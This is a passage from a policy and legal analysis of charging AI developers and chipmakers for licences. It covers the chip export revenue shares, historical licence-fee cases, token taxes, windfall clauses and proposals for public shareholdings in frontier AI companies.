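It is less clear that the government is taxing an export. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could ship it to China without bringing it into the United States. The 15 per cent share might therefore fall outside the clause, although Dong notes that the Supreme Court has not directly decided the point. The H200 does leave from the United States, because the testing rule brings it there first. This lets the government tax the chips as imports, but it also makes them American exports when they are shipped on to China.

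The government can correctly reply that the duty is due when a chip enters the country, whether or not it later leaves, and that a chip made in Arizona and sold to China would not incur it. But the Supreme Court has distinguished general taxes, which the clause permits, from taxes on goods because of their intended export, and there is no obvious reason to tax these chips other than their export. A challenger would have a serious case, and it would be stronger if no chip for domestic use ever incurred the duty.

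### Who could sue

Nvidia and AMD have the clearest injury, but they have a reason not to sue, because the government could refuse the licences if they won. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, did not expect them to sue over a deal they had "agreed" to, though he thought other exporters would eventually sue if such charges became routine.

Dong therefore considers other possible plaintiffs, including Huawei and other chipmakers that compete with Nvidia in China, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and US buyers who may wait longer for chips. The harm to these companies comes from the licences rather than the payments, so they would need to show that the government would have refused the licences if nobody had paid. That is easier to argue for the H200 than for the H20, because the H200 came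 with a revenue share from the start.

She also suggests that states could sue over lost tax. Most states tax a company's net income according to the share of its sales made there. If the duty cut Nvidia's income by $600 million, a state with an 8 per cent tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $4.8 million. This argument holds only on the opposite assumption, that Nvidia would have received the licences without paying. Otherwise there would have been no Chinese sales to tax, and the state gained revenue from the arrangement. On the same assumption, Chinese customers could complain about higher prices, but Dong thinks they are highly unlikely to want to sue.

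As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the chip payments directly. In January two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, arguing that section 4815(c) prohibits the payments, but they sought only access to company records. In August, 25 states challenged a different set of tariffs in the Court of International Trade, according to JURIST's *Multistate coalition files lawsuit in CIT challenging Trump administration global tariffs* (2026). But the chip duty is small, and most states would recover very little by challenging it. Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, its competitors would also struggle to show that the licences still threaten them.

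### A charge for an AI licence

Until Congress creates a licence for frontier models, agencies have no obvious authority to take a share of the models' sales. If the Commerce Department used export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, the ban on fees would presumably apply. It is unclear whether a contribution in kind, such as the computing power Anthropic offered for government testing, would count as a fee.

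Congress has much more freedom. It could create a licence and let the licensing body charge for each review. An annual levy on the whole industry would need clearer statutory authority, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in a companion to the cable case that a fee presupposes an application or a specific service.

Congress could also impose a 15 per cent tax on sales of AI services and make payment a condition of keeping the licence. The bill would have to start in the House of Representatives and the tax would have to be uniform across the states, but the rate would not need to match anyone's costs. Congress could let the licensing authority set the rate, provided it gave the authority a principle to follow. The Supreme Court avoided ruling on such delegation in 1974, but it has since held in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989) and *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress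 can delegate powers to raise revenue under the same fairly loose standard as other powers.

A charge on foreign sales would be harder to defend, because the Export Clause bars taxes on exported "articles". A court would have to decide whether that term covers access to a model in an American data centre when the customer is abroad. A tax on profits would be safer than a tax on revenue, because the Supreme Court has upheld a general tax on net income even for a company that mainly exported. The tax would have to cover all the company's income, not just its foreign earnings.

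A developer might also argue that the condition takes its property. Under a federal programme to support raisin prices, growers had to surrender part of their crop, 47 per cent in one season, as a condition of selling the rest. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this was a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The government had argued that the growers accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed because it did not regard selling an ordinary product as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for people giving up their right to compensation.

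A revenue share takes money rather than goods, which probably matters because the Court confirmed in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes and user fees are not takings. A share that Congress enacted as a tax would therefore probably survive. The case is less helpful to an authority that negotiates each payment separately, because the Court also applied the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits what the government can make people give up in return for a benefit. If officials demand money for a land-use permit, the demand must be connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportionate to it. The doctrine is meant to prevent something very like rent extraction, but this test comes from disputes over land, and a court that applied it to AI would be extending it to a new field.

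Judges might also consider whether a frontier model is dangerous. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government require a pesticide maker to give up some trade secrets in its test data as a condition of selling its product. In *Horne*, the Court distinguished that case partly because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are not. A government that can show a model is dangerous would therefore have more room to attach conditions to its sale. But regulators used the pesticide data to judge safety, and a percentage of sales would not help them do that. A demand for company stock or a copy of the model would be more like the demand for raisins in *Horne* than a demand for cash would be.

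### The milk and wool licences

British judges ruled on a charge for permission a century ago. In 1919 the Food Controller, who regulated scarce food during and after the First World War, fixed a lower price for milk in four south-western counties than in most of England. Dealers had to pay twopence a gallon for a licence to take milk out of those counties. Wilts United Dairies agreed to the charge but did not pay it, so the Attorney-General sued.

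The government lost *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies Ltd* in the Court of Appeal in 1921. Lord Justice Scrutton required "the clearest words" to accept that Parliament had handed over its power to raise money. Lord Justice Atkin added that the company's agreement to pay made no difference. The Food Controller had no right to demand the agreement, could not enforce it, and would have had to return any money paid under protest. The House of Lords upheld the result in 1922, when Lord Buckmaster described the charge as a tax.

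Buckmaster nevertheless thought the company had behaved badly. In a later debate, he said that it owed about £12,000 under a commercial bargain and was bound in honour to pay (Hansard, *Food Controller and Milk Prices*). He also defended the charge because it stopped dealers from buying cheap milk in Devon and keeping the difference when they sold it in industrial towns. The charge therefore had a sensible regulatory purpose, arguably a better one than the chip shares have, but the courts rejected it because Parliament had not authorised it. In 1924 the government accepted that it had to repay the licensees who had paid (Hansard (1924)).

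An Australian case from 1922 is closer to a revenue-sharing licence. During the war the federal government had allowed a company to sell wool tops, which are combed wool ready for spinning, in return for half its net earnings, which the parties called a "licence fee". In *Commonwealth v Colonial Combing, Spinning and Weaving Company Limited*, the High Court of Australia held that the executive had no power to make such a deal without legislation. Justice Isaacs followed the milk case and called the payments taxation. He pointed out that the government had no property rights of its own to transfer when it gave consent.

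Neither case binds an American court, but their reasoning rebuts the argument that the payments are lawful because Nvidia and AMD agreed to them. A company's consent cannot give an official a power that the legislature has withheld.

### What a statute would make public

The legal basis of a charge matters for safety because it affects what outsiders can check. Trump first asked Nvidia for 20 per cent and settled for 15. Export Compliance Daily reported that some BIS officials, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the media. No statute or regulation set the rate, defined the money's purpose or required an audit. A frontier developer making a similar deal could offer a higher percentage in return for a lighter safety review, and there might be no public record of the exchange.

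It was also unclear how the money from the milk charge was used. An official told a parliamentary committee that it would reduce the price of butter and cheese, while a ministry report assigned it to administrative expenses. One of the appeal judges understood that it had gone to the Exchequer for general government use.

The 25 per cent duty is better in this respect because it has a published rate and list of exemptions, but the report justifying it was still secret months after the duty took effect. For an AI licence, Congress could require the authority to publish its receipts and its reasons for each approval. Congress could also enact a flat charge of 15 per cent of sales, send the money to the Treasury and require no safety measures in return. That charge would be lawful, at least for domestic sales, but would not by itself make a model safer.

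## How the share is calculated

A licence that takes 15 per cent also has to define what the 15 per cent applies to. Let *t* be the rate, *S* a developer's sales in a year, *C* the costs that the rules let it deduct, and *B* the amount it charges customers for the tokens they use. The basic formulas are:

- Revenue share = *t* × *S*
- Profit share = *t* × (*S* − *C*), or zero if costs exceed sales
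- Token tax = *t* × *B*

Suppose a developer has sales of 100, with 80 from tokens and 20 from other services, such as setting up systems for customers. Its costs are 70 in one year and 130 in another. The table applies a rate of 15 per cent to each base.

| | Costs of 70 | Costs of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Result before any payment | Profit of 30 | Loss of 30 |
| Revenue share | Pays 15, leaving a profit of 15 | Pays 15, for a loss of 45 |
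| Profit share | Pays 4.5, leaving a profit of 25.5 | Pays nothing, for a loss of 30 |
| Token tax | Pays 12, leaving a profit of 18 | Pays 12, for a loss of 42 |

The developer owes a revenue share of 15 in both years, and in the loss-making year it would have to raise that money from investors or lenders. This could easily happen in AI, where a company may for years spend more on chips and training than it earns from customers. Even in the profitable year, the revenue share takes half the profit, so a state would have to set a profit share at 50 per cent to collect the same amount.

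A profit share is easier on a struggling company, but the state has to decide which costs count and when. Suppose 60 of the 130 in costs went on training a new model. If the developer can deduct all 60 at once, it makes a loss and owes nothing. If it has to spread the 60 over three years, its costs this year are 90, its profit is 10, and it owes 1.5.

### The token tax

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should work out how to tax tokens, in case AI displaces workers and governments lose the taxes on their wages. They define the tax as a percentage added to the provider's bill. If a token costs $1 and the rate is 10 per cent, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

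The proposed tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This avoids taxing the same thing twice. If a developer sells tokens for 100 to a software company, which uses them in a product that households buy for 150, a 10 per cent tax on both sales raises 25, while a tax on the final sale alone raises 15. But the exemption might remove a large part of the tax base, because businesses buy much of what frontier developers sell. A law firm's purchase of a model to replace junior staff would presumably be exempt too, although the tax is meant to make up for that sort of displacement.

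By contrast, Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a token tax on "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The tax would be a fixed sum per unit, "a fraction of a cent", instead of a percentage of the price.

OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million output tokens, or 0.003 cents per token. A tax of a tenth of a cent per token would come to $1,000 per million tokens, more than 30 times the price. A tax equal to 10 per cent of the price would be 0.0003 cents per token. If the price later fell to $3 per million, the same fixed tax would equal 100 per cent of it. A legislature would therefore have to keep revising a per-unit tax as prices changed, whereas a percentage tax would adjust automatically.

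### Collecting and auditing a token tax

Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the developer's models calculate the tax and report it to the government. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and for what kind of work. The audit would have up to three stages, with each one used only if the one before it failed:

1. **Black-box count.** The cloud company keeps its own log of tokens and compares it with the number the developer reports, without looking inside the model.
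2. **Norm rate.** The authority charges for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses each time it runs, with separate averages for different languages. The idea comes from Norway's system for taxing companies that might under-report.
3. **White-box audit.** The developer gives outside auditors enough information about how the model generates text for them to confirm the count.

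Counting tokens is difficult because the number in a sentence depends on its language and on the software that splits it up. Many models also produce reasoning that customers never see. A developer could secretly run a cheaper model than it claims. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the first two stages, so for now a government would have to rely on white-box audits, which developers are likely to resist to protect their trade secrets.

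There is also a conflict of interest when the cloud company and the developer are the same business, as with Google. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but then nobody independent would keep the log.

A percentage tax may not need most of these measures. If a customer pays $1,000, a 10 per cent tax is $100 whether the bill covers 30 million tokens or 40 million, and tax officials already know how to check invoices against bank records. The token count matters mainly when the charge is a fixed amount per token, or when the customer gets the tokens free or bundled with something else.

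The same distinction weakens one of their arguments against taxing computation directly. They point out that if a developer halves the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens, a computation tax falls by half while a token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but under their own percentage formula the tax would also fall if the developer passed the savings on through a lower price.

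### Amodei's 3 per cent and the bills in Congress

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. According to The Decoder, he also suggested a "token tax", under which the government would receive 3 per cent of the revenue every time a model made money and redistribute it. He acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest.

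This is a revenue share, despite its name. The developer in the table would owe 3 if all its sales came from its models, whether it made a profit or a loss. Amodei left open how the government would define the revenue or redistribute it.

A bill in the House of Representatives has filled in more of the details. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). It would fund a public jobs programme. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a company that tracks legislation, gives the formula, in which the developer pays the larger of:

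- 2 per cent of the fair market value of the tokens its models process
- 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services plus certain transactions with related companies

Casar said that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token" to avoid the tax (TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*). But the token measure exceeds the revenue measure only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. For a developer that sells tokens worth 100 for 100, the revenue measure gives 3 and the token measure gives 2, so it would pay 3. If it also gave away tokens worth another 100, the token measure would rise to 4, and it would pay 4. The tax would therefore usually work as a revenue share, and the token measure would apply to companies that give away a lot of use.

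These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent and rise when it goes higher. The unemployment measure includes people who have given up looking for work. Casar argues that a tax on AI use would grow with the job losses it is meant to address, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. However, the rate would also rise in a recession that AI had not caused, just when developers' customers were cutting back.

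Senator Mark Kelly's September 2026 bill combines a 5 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI use and a 50 per cent tax on excess profits, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. An excess profits tax applies only to profit above the level the law treats as normal. If that level were 20, the developer in the table would pay 5 on its profit of 30, and nothing in the year it made a loss.

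These are all general taxes, but a legislature could use the same formulas in a licence.

### The windfall clause

An earlier proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), suggested that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits too large to earn without an economically transformative breakthrough. Companies would owe nothing below that level. The money would go towards benefiting humanity broadly, not to the state that licensed the company.

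The longer version of the proposal, published in 2020, set out an example with brackets like those of an income tax. They depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

| Part of the company's annual profit | Share it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product | Nothing |
| From 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
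| From 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

If gross world product were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $80 billion would donate nothing. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would donate nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total of $209 billion is about 10 per cent of its profit.

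The high threshold means the promise costs companies little to sign, and the aim was to have them commit before any had a serious prospect of such profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models competing developers and finds that they would gain from joining in a wide range of scenarios. This result comes only from a model, and a company that had actually made $2 trillion could afford a long legal fight to avoid paying.

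The clause would also do nothing about harm from a developer with ordinary profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents it as a middle way between philanthropy and taxation, while the bills of 2026 instead propose compulsory taxes that start much earlier. But Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing in a token tax only once AI profits reach "transformative levels".

### Israel's research royalties

For decades, Israel has charged companies a percentage of sales in return for state support. Under a 1984 law, the government pays part of the cost of approved industrial research through what is now the Israel Innovation Authority. The company typically pays royalties of 3 to 5 per cent of its sales of the resulting products until it has repaid the grant with interest.

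A company that received a grant of 10 and had sales of 100 a year would pay 3 a year at the lowest of those rates. Ignoring interest, it would finish repaying the grant in the fourth year. If the product never sold, the company would owe no royalties. So the state shares the risk of the research and can collect only a limited amount. A revenue-sharing licence like the one for the H20 chip has neither feature, because the government contributed no money to developing the chip and would collect for as long as Nvidia kept selling it.

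The Israeli scheme also requires a company to get the authority's approval before transferring know-how from the research abroad, and the company may have to pay up to six times the grant, plus interest, to do so. Moving manufacturing abroad can raise the total royalties to as much as three times the grant. The restrictions on know-how continue after the company has repaid the grant. These terms were designed to keep jobs and technology in Israel, but a state that had funded a frontier model could use similar ones to stop the developer from moving it to a country with weaker rules.

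Evidence on the scheme is mostly about the grants. Saul Lach's *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (2002) found that they greatly increased small Israeli companies' own spending on research but had no clear effect on large companies' spending. Frontier developers are much more like the large companies, if they are like either. The study does not separate the effect of the royalty from that of the grant, so it provides little evidence of what a royalty would do on its own.

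### India's proposed training licence

In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper proposing a compulsory licence for training AI on copyrighted work. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and rights holders could not refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of revenue as royalties once they commercialised their models.

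A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of global revenue from the AI systems, and a central body would collect and distribute it to rights holders. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, dissented. The working paper opened a consultation, and Parliament would need to amend the law for the proposal to take effect.

Like a revenue-sharing licence, the Indian scheme would give permission in return for a percentage of revenue, but the money would go to writers, musicians and publishers, so the government would have less of a financial reason to approve a model. But the licence covers training data and not what the model can do, so an unsafe model could meet every condition.

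*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026) proposes a compulsory licence with one charge for each major training run and another for large-scale commercial use. The training charge would depend on factors such as computing power, dataset size and the model's capabilities. Developers would owe it even for models they never sell, but could avoid the levy by reaching their own agreements with rights holders. The proposal comes from researchers at the University of Southampton and is not UK government policy.

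### AI inside a larger product

All these formulas are simplest when a company sells AI and nothing else. Many companies put it into products that people already buy. Suppose a company sold an office suite for $30 a month, then added an AI assistant and raised the price to $40. It also sells the assistant separately for $20. There are at least three defensible answers to how much of the $40 is AI revenue:

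| Method | AI revenue | 15 per cent share |
|---|---|---|
| The increase in price | $10 | $1.50 |
| A split in proportion to the separate prices of $30 and $20 | $16 | $2.40 |
| The whole price | $40 | $6.00 |

The company would prefer the first method, and could reduce its payment to zero by adding the assistant without raising the price. Taxing the whole price would prevent this, but would also tax the spreadsheet. The fair-market-value rule in Casar's bill is another solution, because it counts the tokens the assistant uses, whatever the customer paid for them. It works best if the developer sells similar tokens separately, because officials can then refer to their price.

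A free chatbot funded by advertising raises the same problem because the user pays nothing and the advertiser is not buying AI. Kelly's tax on digital advertising would cover that revenue, as well as much advertising unrelated to AI. Javanshir and colleagues would explicitly count services funded by advertising or by another part of the business, but someone would still have to decide how much of that money to attribute to the model.

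Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that governments can define even the basic unit, the token. Tokens can be "multiplied, divided, rearranged infinite number of ways", he told Bloomberg Government. Rep. Greg Casar counters that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. Casar is right about direct sales, where buyer and seller have already agreed on how to count usage, but Holtz-Eakin's objection is stronger for bundles, where they don't need to.

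Taxing an input such as electricity does not remove the problem. Electricity can be metered reliably, but Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the electricity behind a search engine should count as AI use if the results later help to train a model. They also point out that a government has to choose whether to charge the developer, the company that deploys the model or the owner of the data centre. If each sells to the next and all three owe a percentage of sales, the government charges for the same computation several times.

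### Sales between related companies

A developer can reduce what it owes under a revenue share by selling to a sister company at a low price. Suppose it sells access to its model to the sister company for 10, and the sister company sells that access to the public for 100. If only the developer holds the revenue-sharing licence, a 15 per cent share raises 1.5 instead of 15, even though the group earns the same amount.

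The authority could respond by valuing the internal sale at the price an unrelated buyer would pay. Tax officials already do this for multinational companies, but it is difficult for a frontier model because few unrelated buyers purchase anything comparable. Charging the share on the group's first sale to an outsider would be simpler. Casar's bill instead includes certain transactions between related companies in the tax base, which closes the gap but could count the same revenue twice if the outside sale were also taxable.

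A developer could avoid a profit share by inflating its costs. It could transfer its patents and model to a sister company in a low-tax country and pay a large fee to use them. A fee of 30 would increase its costs from 70 to 100 and eliminate its profit. A revenue share would still raise 15, which is a good reason for a government to prefer it, even though it burdens companies with real losses.

### Models released for free

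Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. A developer that does this has no sales of the model, so it owes nothing under a 15 per cent share, however widely people use the model. The model may still be valuable to the developer because it attracts customers to its other products.

A cloud company that charges for access to such a model has sales, so the authority could charge it. A company that downloads the model and runs it on its own computers is a harder case. Under Rep. Greg Casar's bill, the company deploying the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to his *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

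That condition will be hard to apply. An established firm that dismisses 50 clerks has reduced its workforce costs, but a new competitor that never hired any clerks may be able to claim it has not. Officials would also have to find out whether the company was using the model at all. For this, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into monitoring advanced chips and keeping an international register of them. That would be a lot of surveillance to enforce a 2 or 3 per cent tax, though a government might also want it for safety reasons.

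### Where the use takes place

A customer in Greece may use an American developer's model in a Norwegian data centre. If Norway charges for the computing, the developer can send the work to another country without the customer noticing. Irwin and colleagues would instead let Greece charge, because the customer is there. Moving the work would then not change the tax, and countries without their own AI companies would receive some of the money.

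A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. A tax like this makes sense for local problems such as strain on the power grid, because those problems leave if the data centre does. It is less suited to claiming a share of the value of AI, because a developer could move its data centres abroad and still serve American customers.

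Value-added tax (VAT) is a well-tested precedent for charging where the customer is. About 170 countries levy it, and many already apply it to digital services from abroad. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American research group that favours low and simple taxes, would rather extend VAT to more digital services than create a tax on AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly recommends simple rules, low rates and broad bases. With a broad VAT, nobody needs to decide how much of an office suite is AI. But VAT gives a government no particular power over frontier developers, and gaining that power is the reason for putting the payment in a licence.

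The customer's location can be unclear as well. A multinational company might buy access through its Irish office for staff in 20 countries. Ireland would receive all the money if the authority went by billing address, but the money would be spread across all 20 countries if it went by login records. An automated agent that runs overnight in a data centre for no particular employee has no obvious location. The authority could use the billing address for small customers and require large ones to report where their staff are.

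To enforce a levy, a government needs something it can withhold from the developer. Javanshir and colleagues would attach their levy to deployment in the British market, with civil penalties, exclusion from public contracts and restrictions on platforms for companies that do not comply. Britain could then restrict what a developer sold in London, even though it could not control a training run in Texas. Large markets have more power to enforce such a levy, because a developer might leave a small one.

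### When several states claim a share

If the United States charged because the developer is American, Norway because the data centre is there and Greece because the customer is there, each could take 15 per cent of the same 100 in revenue. The total of 45 would exceed the developer's profit of 30. Tax treaties may not help, because they mainly cover taxes on income, not revenue.

States could avoid this by agreeing that only the customer's country may charge, or by crediting what the developer has already paid elsewhere. They could also divide the sales between them. If they assigned 60 to Greece, 30 to the United States and 10 to Norway, and each charged 15 per cent of its portion, the payments would be 9, 4.5 and 1.5. The total would be 15, the same as a single state would have collected.

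Charging a share of global revenue, as in the Indian proposal, makes agreement between countries more urgent. If ten countries each took 2 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue, they would together take 20 per cent. The developer could not reduce the bill by selling less in one of those countries unless it left that country altogether. If each country charged only on local sales, their claims would not overlap.

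The developers' home countries may not accept even that. When European governments taxed the local revenue of large digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes and recommend that countries adopt them in groups. The European Union's market is large enough to make this plausible. A small country acting alone would have to weigh revenue worth a few per cent of local AI sales against tariffs on all its exports to the United States.

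## Public shareholdings as an alternative to a revenue share

Several of the most ambitious American proposals of 2026 would give the government stock in AI developers instead of a percentage of their sales. One attraction of stock is that the government does not have to decide which sales count as AI or where each customer is, because it owns a fraction of the whole company.

Shareholdings also involve larger sums, because investors value frontier developers mainly for the profits they expect in later years. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. A 5 per cent stake would have been worth about $75 billion. A 15 per cent revenue share would need $500 billion of sales to raise as much.

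Stock is also easier for the company to give up. A loss-making developer has to find cash for a revenue share, but it can create new shares at almost no cost. The existing shareholders bear the loss instead. If a company with 95 shares issues five more to the state, their stake falls from 100 to 95 per cent.

### What the state gains and loses

The table compares a 15 per cent revenue share with a 5 per cent shareholding for a hypothetical developer with sales of $40 billion a year and a market value of $1 trillion.

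| Event | Revenue share this year | Shareholding |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | $6 billion in cash | Stock worth $50 billion, but no cash unless the company pays a dividend |
| A new model, not yet on sale, raises the market value by 20 per cent | No change | Gains $10 billion on paper |
| The developer gives a model away, and the market value rises by 5 per cent | No change | Gains $2.5 billion on paper |
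| An accident halves the market value, but customers stay until their contracts end next year | No change | Loses $25 billion on paper |

A state that owns stock in an AI company loses money as soon as investors expect an accident to hurt the company, while a state with a revenue share loses money only when customers leave, which may happen after the officials who approved the model are out of office.

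But the share price reflects only what an accident costs the company. In the earlier example, an accident costs outsiders $200 billion. If courts made the developer pay for all of the damage, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $10 billion, ignoring lost customers. If they made it pay only $10 billion, the stake would lose $0.5 billion and the public would bear the other $190 billion. Stock therefore gives the state a strong financial reason to prevent an accident only where the developer already has such a reason.

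Stock in a single developer also rewards the state when that developer overtakes its rivals, which could make officials less willing to slow it down. A fund with equal stakes in every leading developer would gain little from one beating another. MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, has a roughly similar portfolio, with investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Such a fund would still lose if a newcomer took business from all these developers, and the American Action Forum warns that a shareholder government could protect established firms.

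### OpenAI's 5 per cent

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched public ownership to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times gave the terms in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's latest model had been through weeks of government scrutiny. OpenAI suggested that each leading American developer put 5 per cent of its equity into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. That fund invests the state's oil money in stocks and pays dividends to residents and the state government.

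A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $43 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. The talks were early and "conceptual", and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. The reported terms are financial, with no mention of votes, board seats or safety conditions.

The comparison with Alaska is imperfect because the Alaskan and Norwegian funds hold money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, points out (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). According to The Financial Express, supporters answer that AI relies heavily on data the public created. That is a reasonable case for sharing the proceeds, but much of the data belongs to particular writers, musicians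 and publishers, who have a stronger claim than the government.

### Taxes payable in stock

Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, proposed a compulsory version in the Columbia Journal of Tax Law in 2025. "Systemically important" AI firms would pay a new tax in shares, which a publicly managed trust would hold. Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* quotes their explanation that each firm would issue shares in proportion to its existing share classes. If 80 per cent of a company's stock were ordinary shares and 20 per cent carried extra votes, the trust would receive the same mixture. Bearer-Friend told The Financial Express that the government would not get a controlling stake.

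They argue that the tax would also be harder to avoid. A company could no longer report profits to its shareholders and none to the tax office, because the public would be a shareholder. If it moved profits to a sister company in a low-tax country, the trust would still own its share of the parent company that owned both.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, built on their work in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced on 18 June. Leddy and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* describe the main terms:

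- A company owes the tax once its annual receipts from AI pass $200 million. AI includes data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models.
- The company pays once, in voting stock amounting to 50 per cent of its equity. It must also hand over half of any stock it issues later, including stock for employees.
- A company with other businesses must separate them from its AI business within 90 days. The two cannot share directors or officers.
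- Seven commissioners run the fund. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.
- The fund pays out 5 per cent of its value each year, partly as direct payments to Americans.
- A company that fails to hand over the stock owes a penalty of $1 million on top.

The $1 million penalty would hardly matter next to half of Anthropic, which was worth $750 billion at its offer price. The separation rule is a bigger problem. Axios compares it to dividing a company into online and offline businesses in 1998, shortly before the two became impossible to tell apart. The rule would again require deciding how much of an office suite is AI, and this time the answer would determine who owned the business.

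Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay more than $1,000 a person, according to Newsday. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The source of the cash is less clear. AI companies typically pay no dividends, as Avi-Yonah notes, and the bill bars the fund from selling its shares, according to Axios. If the companies did pay dividends, the private owners of the other half would receive the same amount as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the public to receive $350 billion. The fund might instead borrow against its stock, one of the uses that LPE Project suggests for a holding of this size.

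The senator's office also claims that the companies, "not the federal government", would bear the losses if their value fell (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for the stock. If the stock halved in value, the annual payment would halve too.

### The Intel stake

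The closest working precedent is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. On 22 August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. The government paid the $8.9 billion price with money it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government.

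When the government took the stock, it gave up the profit-sharing and repayment terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant. Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that the deal also dropped the project milestones, such as finishing construction, that Intel would have had to reach to receive the $5.7 billion. A public shareholding thus replaced a profit share, and the government lost some of its power over what Intel built. In a similar deal with a frontier developer, the government could give up safety conditions in exchange for stock.

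One part of the deal discourages Intel from selling control of its chip-manufacturing business. The government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in that business falls below 51 per cent. That purchase would reduce other shareholders' percentage ownership of Intel, so they have a reason to oppose such a sale.

The stake's value peaked at $61.7 billion on 30 June 2026 and had fallen to $27.1 billion by 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Both figures count all 433.3 million shares, but Intel holds some back until it receives further Secure Enclave payments. Kasanmascheff's figures imply that Intel had delivered about 299 million shares by late September, which would have been worth about $18.7 billion on 1 December. That is more than 20 times what the chip sales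 to China could have raised for the government, though it remains a paper value until the government sells.

Intel had little choice about the deal, according to documents from a shareholder lawsuit. Eleven days after Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, a Commerce Department lawyer told its chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). Intel and the department both say the deal was legal. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*).

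### No American stake in a frontier developer yet

In June 2026 Trump said that a public stake in AI companies would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). In an interview on 28 September he ruled out nationalising the leading developers but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

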